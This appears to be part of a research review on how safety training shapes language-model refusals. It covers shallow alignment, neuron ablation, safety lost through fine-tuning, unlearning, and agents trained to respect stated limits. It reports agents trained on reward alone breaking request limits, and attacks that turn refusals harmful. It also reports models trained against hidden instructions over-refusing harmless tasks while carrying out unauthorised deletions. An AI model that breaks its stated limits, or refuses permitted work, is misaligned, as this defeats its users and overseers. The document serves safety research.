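The researchers' own method, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), replaces the fixed refusal with a response that explains what is wrong with the particular request. On XSTest, the model trained with NEST refused about as many harmless prompts as the one trained on fixed refusals. NEST seems to change the content of refusals more than it changes which requests the model refuses.

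How well avoidance appears to carry over also depends on how harm is measured. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged 92.5% of answers from a Llama-3 model without safety training, 44.6% after training on fixed refusals and 35.6% after NEST. The share of answers with usable harmful detail fell much less, from 27.5% to 23.5% and 20.8% respectively. Most of the answers that Llama Guard stopped flagging were therefore probably of little practical use to someone planning harm. Testing whether a policy has learned to withhold dangerous detail requires measuring that detail directly.

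### Avoiding harm throughout a response

In 2025, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. A response that opens with "I cannot" usually remains a refusal. If a response opens differently, the model may continue much as it would have before safety training.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens. A language model tends to continue in the direction its text has already taken, which the paper calls autoregressive consistency. Even a model without safety training will usually finish a refusal once someone has written the beginning. Only the opening is unlikely for such a model, so most of the learning happens there.

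The argument depends on how much the model learns from each token. When a model is trained to reproduce a text, the gradient that raises each token's logit is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. The gradient is 0.95 for the first word of a refusal if its probability is 0.05, but only 0.01 for a later word whose probability is already 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this for ordinary training on refusals and for DPO, assuming that later tokens are almost certain. The proof doesn't directly cover Safe RLHF, in which the policy learns from its own responses.

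Their measurements support a weaker version of that assumption. They tested two Llama models on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at roughly 0.5, far from certainty, so each later token still gets a push of about 0.5. In a 50-token refusal, the last 45 tokens would together get a much larger push than the first five.

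The explanation can still hold, because the training updates on later tokens may cancel. Suppose that after "I cannot", the untrained model writes "help" half the time, and half of the refusals in the training data also continue with "help". Those examples raise the logit of "help" by 0.5 and the others lower it by 0.5, so on average it doesn't change. Training on later tokens changes the model little as long as the refusals continue as the untrained model would have continued them.

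A developer can check for shallow training by comparing the next-token probabilities of the policy and the reference model at each point in the same text. If the two models still agree late in a harmful response, training has not taught the policy to stop. Such agreement is not a problem late in a refusal, since both models would go on refusing.

A response that opens safely can also turn harmful later. Lyu and colleagues found that an attack could cause this even after a long stretch of refusal. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the model did something similar without their attack, discussing murder weapons between two refusals. A test that checked only for an apology in the first sentence would have counted that answer as safe.

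Lyu and colleagues therefore propose training the policy to recover. For each harmful request, their method searches for a partial response that the current policy is likely to continue harmfully, then trains the policy to return to a refusal from there. This made their models more resistant to the attack they had studied.

Training a model to follow an unsafe beginning with a safe response can increase its rate of harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this method, which Qi and colleagues had proposed. With fixed refusals, it cut Mistral's rate from 24% to 16%, but raised Qwen's from 49% to 65% and Llama's from 42% to 77%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that including the unsafe text in training can lead a model to produce it.

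In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) divide pretraining documents into segments of about 100 words and add a short label after each, marking it as safe or naming the kind of harm. The text ends after an unsafe label, so the model learns to stop there. They compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way with two others of the same size. All three refused nearly every direct harmful request, but the model trained with labels gave the fewest harmful responses under attack, a difference that testing only direct requests would have missed.

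### Where refusals sit in the network

Safety behaviour can also depend on a small part of the network. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) cites studies in which disabling a few thousand neurons removed a model's refusals but hardly affected its other abilities.

To remedy this, they train the model to be safe without those neurons. They find the neurons by comparing the network's activity on closely matched harmful and harmless prompts, then switch them off in stages while training the model with preference pairs, until it has to refuse harmful requests using other parts of the network. They tried this on four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The trained models remained largely safe even when the researchers disabled three times as many neurons as in the original models, and they also resisted many prompt-only attacks. A defence based on negative preference optimization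 left safety as concentrated as before.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution against concluding from such work that safety training merely adds a filter to an otherwise unchanged model. Researchers have located refusal in a few components of particular models, which suggests that some refusal behaviour is separable from the rest. It doesn't show that all safe behaviour is separable, or that other models work the same way. A model that has lost its refusals might still recognise a dangerous request or add a warning to its answer.

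The number of neurons a rule depends on also doesn't show whether the model has learned a boundary. A rule that reacts to alarming words could be spread across the whole network and resist damage very well, while a good rule could depend on a handful of neurons and be easy to remove.

### After further training

Companies often train a released model further on their own examples, which may contain nothing harmful. Zhang and colleagues imitated this by training their models on 10,000 of Alpaca's ordinary instructions after safety training. They compared the original pairs from the Safe RLHF project with pairs chosen by NEST. The table shows the share of harmful answers on AdvBench:

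| Model | Pairs used for safety training | After safety training | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Original | 0.06% | 75.40% |
| Mistral | NEST | 0.19% | 71.28% |
| Vicuna | Original | 7.56% | 48.53% |
| Vicuna | NEST | 3.53% | 45.83% |
| Alpaca | Original | 66.32% | 86.79% |
| Alpaca | NEST | 58.05% | 84.35% |

Mistral at first avoided harmful answers almost perfectly, but after ordinary training it gave them on three-quarters of the prompts. The first test showed that the avoidance carried over to new requests, but did not measure how easily ordinary training would undo it.

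Zhang and colleagues blame the narrowness of stock refusals. When they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, half of its replies began with "I cannot provide information". They argue that such replies are outliers, only weakly connected to the rest of what the model writes, and that they are easy to learn and easy to overwrite.

They also measured the size of the training update that different replies would cause in the model's output layer. A fixed refusal gave 58.6, an arbitrary fixed string 54.4, a fixed explanation 26.2, and responses written for each prompt 7.3. The responses written for each prompt were already close to what the model would write, so they required less change. This measurement used only four prompts, and the responses differed in length as well as content.

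For DPO, NEST draws 50 candidate responses from the policy and scores them with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Among the safe ones, it picks the response with the lowest product of reward and cost. For example, a refusal with a reward of 1 and a cost of −10 has a product of −10, while an explanation with a reward of 5 and a cost of −4 has a product of −20. So NEST picks the explanation, even though the cost model rates the refusal as safer.

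NEST's benefit for retention is smaller than the differences in the final column. All three NEST models ended with fewer harmful answers, but Vicuna and Alpaca had also started with fewer. Their rates rose by 42 and 26 points with NEST, compared with 41 and 20 with the original pairs. Only Mistral's rate rose less with NEST. The method did better when the researchers trained Llama-3-8B directly on example responses. The share of harmful answers rose from 35% to 61% with NEST, and from 42% to 80% with fixed refusals.

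These results don't show whether further training erased what the models had learned about harm or only their tendency to act on it. A developer could test this by asking the retrained model to classify requests as harmful or harmless. If it still classified them well but answered the harmful ones anyway, the training would have removed only the tendency to act on the distinction. Ulurmak and Kurban describe an experiment on GPT-3.5 that is consistent with this. A small amount of harmful training greatly weakened the model's safety behaviour, and restoring safety-related knowledge brought part of it back. They note that other explanations are possible.

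### Recovery after unlearning

Unlearning raises the same question about content that a developer has tried to remove. NPO can make a model's answers about TOFU's invented authors resemble those of a model that was never trained on them. But a model could give such answers because it has lost the facts or because it has only become less likely to state them.

Light retraining can distinguish these cases. A developer could retrain the unlearned model on 5 of the 20 questions about each forgotten author, then ask it the other 15. The first five might help a model guess some of the other answers, so the developer should also retrain the comparison model, which never saw those authors, in the same way. If the unlearned model then answers far more of the 15 correctly than the comparison model does, it must have kept some of the facts.

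One reason to expect some recovery is that NPO's push fades during training. In the earlier example of a 200-token response, NPO with β at 1 almost stops once the probability of each token has fallen from 0.80 to 0.78. Further training that happened to raise each token back to 0.80 would make the whole response about 158 times as probable. NPO keeps pushing for longer with a smaller β, so the developer should run the retraining test at several values of β. The test should also include retraining on unrelated text, since customers who train the model further will rarely be trying to restore the suppressed responses.

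Harmful content can also appear in a model that never learned it directly. Li and colleagues showed this using an artificial world of invented drug effects. In that world, a model may describe a drug's effects, including dangerous ones, and may name a drug that produces a safe outcome, but it must not name a drug for someone who wants to cause a dangerous one. The researchers removed every statement that started with a dangerous outcome and then gave its cause. They trained a small model from scratch on the remaining statements and taught it to refuse harmful requests.

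The model refused direct requests, but after further training on harmless data, attempts to obtain the forbidden answers succeeded 43.2% of the time. It had learned which drug causes which danger by training on the side effects, and how to infer a drug from an outcome by training on the safe outcomes. Removing the dangerous side effects as well brought the success rate close to zero, but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

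With the regular safety labels, the success rate was 2.2% and accuracy was 75%. The labels worked without removing the knowledge, which the model needs to answer honestly about side effects. In this world, whether an answer is harmful depends on what the user is trying to do with the same fact, so forgetting facts could not have taught the model where the boundary is.

### Training an agent to respect a stated limit

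The best evidence that training can teach a boundary comes from tasks in which the model has to act. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained an agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task) in simulated workplaces. In one task, the agent completes jobs using both local computing and requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the software doesn't enforce the limit.

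In every training conflict Shen built, the agent can reach the task's basic goal within the rules, but at least one way of breaking them earns more reward than any way of keeping them. An agent trained only for reward therefore has a reason to break the rules. A program confirms both conditions by running an example of each.

The safety training subtracts a fixed penalty, λ, from the reward of any attempt that breaks a rule at any point. The best compliant strategy then beats every violation if

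$$\lambda > V_{\text{violating}} - V_{\text{compliant}}$$

where the two values are the highest rewards available with and without a violation. If these are 0.95 and 0.70, any penalty above 0.25 is enough. Shen set λ to 1. The penalty is the same for one extra request as for twenty, so it gives an agent that has already broken the limit no reason to stop. On the other hand, the agent can't offset a violation with good behaviour in other attempts, as a policy can under a limit on average harm.

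Shen started with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and trained one version on the task reward alone and another with the penalty. Each version made several attempts at a task, and training reinforced those that scored best. Neither version saw examples of compliant behaviour. In the test, each version tried each of 24 tasks twice under a tight limit on requests and twice under a higher limit, with nothing else about the tasks changed.

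| | Before training | Trained on reward alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight limit: finished without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Tight limit: violation that beat every compliant strategy | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Tight limit: useful work, where 1 is full completion | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Higher limit: used the extra permission lawfully | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
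| Higher limit: useful work | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three versions reached the basic goal in every attempt under the tight limit, so the differences in the first row come only from violations. The version trained with the penalty broke the limit less often than the starting model and did more work when it had permission. In one pair of tasks, it made 9 requests under the tight limit and 17 under the higher one.

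Such pairs test an agent the way the history lesson and the trade-name instructions tested the keyword rule, by changing one relevant feature and keeping everything else the same. A model that had only become wary of outside requests would have used few of them under either limit. This one changed its behaviour when the permission changed, as we would expect if it had learned a boundary. The gain over the starting model was nine attempts out of 48, so its exact size is uncertain.

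The agent could have learned only to stay below a number in its instructions. Shen therefore tried new tasks with other limits and different wording. In 288 attempts with limits below the highest level, the agent trained with the penalty committed one profitable violation, the starting model committed 10, and the agent trained on reward alone committed 135. Shen then gave each account its own allowance, a rule absent from training. The penalty-trained agent committed violations of any kind in 15 of 96 attempts, compared with 33 for the starting model.

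The results were more mixed when the type of rule changed. In one set of tasks, the agent has to publish work with a valid test report and approval, but the owner changes the requirements after the first report. The agent trained with the penalty had seen only resource limits in training, yet it finished safely in 89% of attempts, compared with 67% for the starting model. When the tasks also involved permissions that the owner withdrew and later restored in a different form, it finished safely in only 56%, compared with 42% for the starting model. When the agent was instead trained on test reports and tested on resource limits, it broke the rules in 39 of 62 attempts, as often as the starting model.

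The penalty was also much less effective against a habit the agent had already learned. Shen took an agent trained on reward alone and continued its training, with and without the penalty. On the task with outside requests, the agent still broke the rules in 34 of 48 attempts with the penalty, compared with 44 without it. Developers therefore have good reason to penalise violations from the start of training.

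Much of this success depends on conditions that Safe RLHF doesn't have. A program detects every violation there, so the agent can't exploit a cost model's mistakes, and the instructions state the rule. Training on harm labels has to teach the policy both what the rule is and how to follow it.

### When the limit is missing from the text

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that no training can make an agent's actions safe when the model doesn't know what the user has authorised. They distinguish harmful content, such as instructions for a crime, from harmful actions. A command to delete an account contains no harmful words. Whether it is harmful depends on whether the user allowed it:

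$$\text{auth}(a) \not\subseteq A$$

Here auth(*a*) is the authority that the action uses and *A* is the authority that the user granted. The source of the instruction also matters, since an agent may read text from a stranger that tells it to do something. If the model has neither piece of information, training can only teach it to react to wording that tends to accompany attacks.

They support this with three earlier studies. In one, training models to reject hidden instructions made them more likely to treat harmless tasks as suspicious and also easier to exploit. The trained models failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the untrained model. One trained model also carried out unauthorised deletions in 78% of a set of attacks that lacked the usual warning words, whereas the untrained model had refused.

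Li and Zhao conclude that developers can't build safe action into a model's parameters and should enforce it from outside. A separate program would compare each action with the user's permissions. If an action exceeded them, the program would block it, narrow it or refer it to a person.

This doesn't conflict with Shen's experiment as long as the argument is only about missing information. Shen's agent could read its limit and any changes the owner made to the rules during a task, and training taught it to use that information. If Shen had deleted the limit from the instructions, the two versions of each task would have looked identical, and no agent could have known whether to make 9 requests or 17.

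The broader conclusion, that safe action can't be learned at all, does conflict with Shen's results. Li and Zhao are right that the text of an action doesn't reveal whether the user allowed it, but a policy's input also includes its instructions and the conversation so far, which often contain that information. In their example, the untrained model refused the deletion, so something in its input must have counted against deleting. They also distinguish actions from content too sharply. The table of drug doses shows that the harm in a text can depend on who is asking, and a prompt may omit that just as it may omit an agent's permissions.

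Shen's results also support their practical advice. The trained agent still broke its limit in 4 of 48 attempts, and the program that detected those violations in order to penalize them could have blocked them instead. But blocking alone wouldn't teach an agent to plan its work to finish within the limit. When the limit is known, a developer can use the same program both to penalize violations and to block them.

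### Norms that conflict

In Shen's tasks, the agent never has to judge whether a limit should give way to something more important. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that current training fails to provide this kind of judgement. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and many successful attacks set these norms against one another, for instance by making a harmful answer look like the helpful one. In Millière's view, training on preferences disposes a model to respond in certain ways to certain prompts, without giving it a general ability to notice that two norms conflict and work out which matters more in the case at hand.

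People are vulnerable to similar manipulation, but Millière draws on moral psychology to argue that they resist it better because they can stop and reason about their first reaction. He also argues that training models to reason at length before answering has not solved the problem and may introduce new weaknesses.

Safe RLHF partly fits this description because the limit and the multiplier set the trade-off between helpfulness and harm, so the policy learns the results of the weighing without doing any itself. Shen's penalty likewise always puts the rule above the reward.

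The policy may be able to do more than repeat its training examples. A disposition can be broad, and Shen's agent followed a rule about separate accounts that it had never encountered. Millière defines alignment by how a system behaves, so a lack of deliberation matters mainly if it leads to failures that a more reflective system would avoid. Those failures should appear in conflicts that training has not already settled. In the request for drug doses, a developer could separately vary the evidence that the user is a nurse, the urgency of the patient's need and the danger of the dose. If the policy has learned to weigh these considerations, its answer should change as each becomes stronger or weaker and stay the same when only the wording changes.
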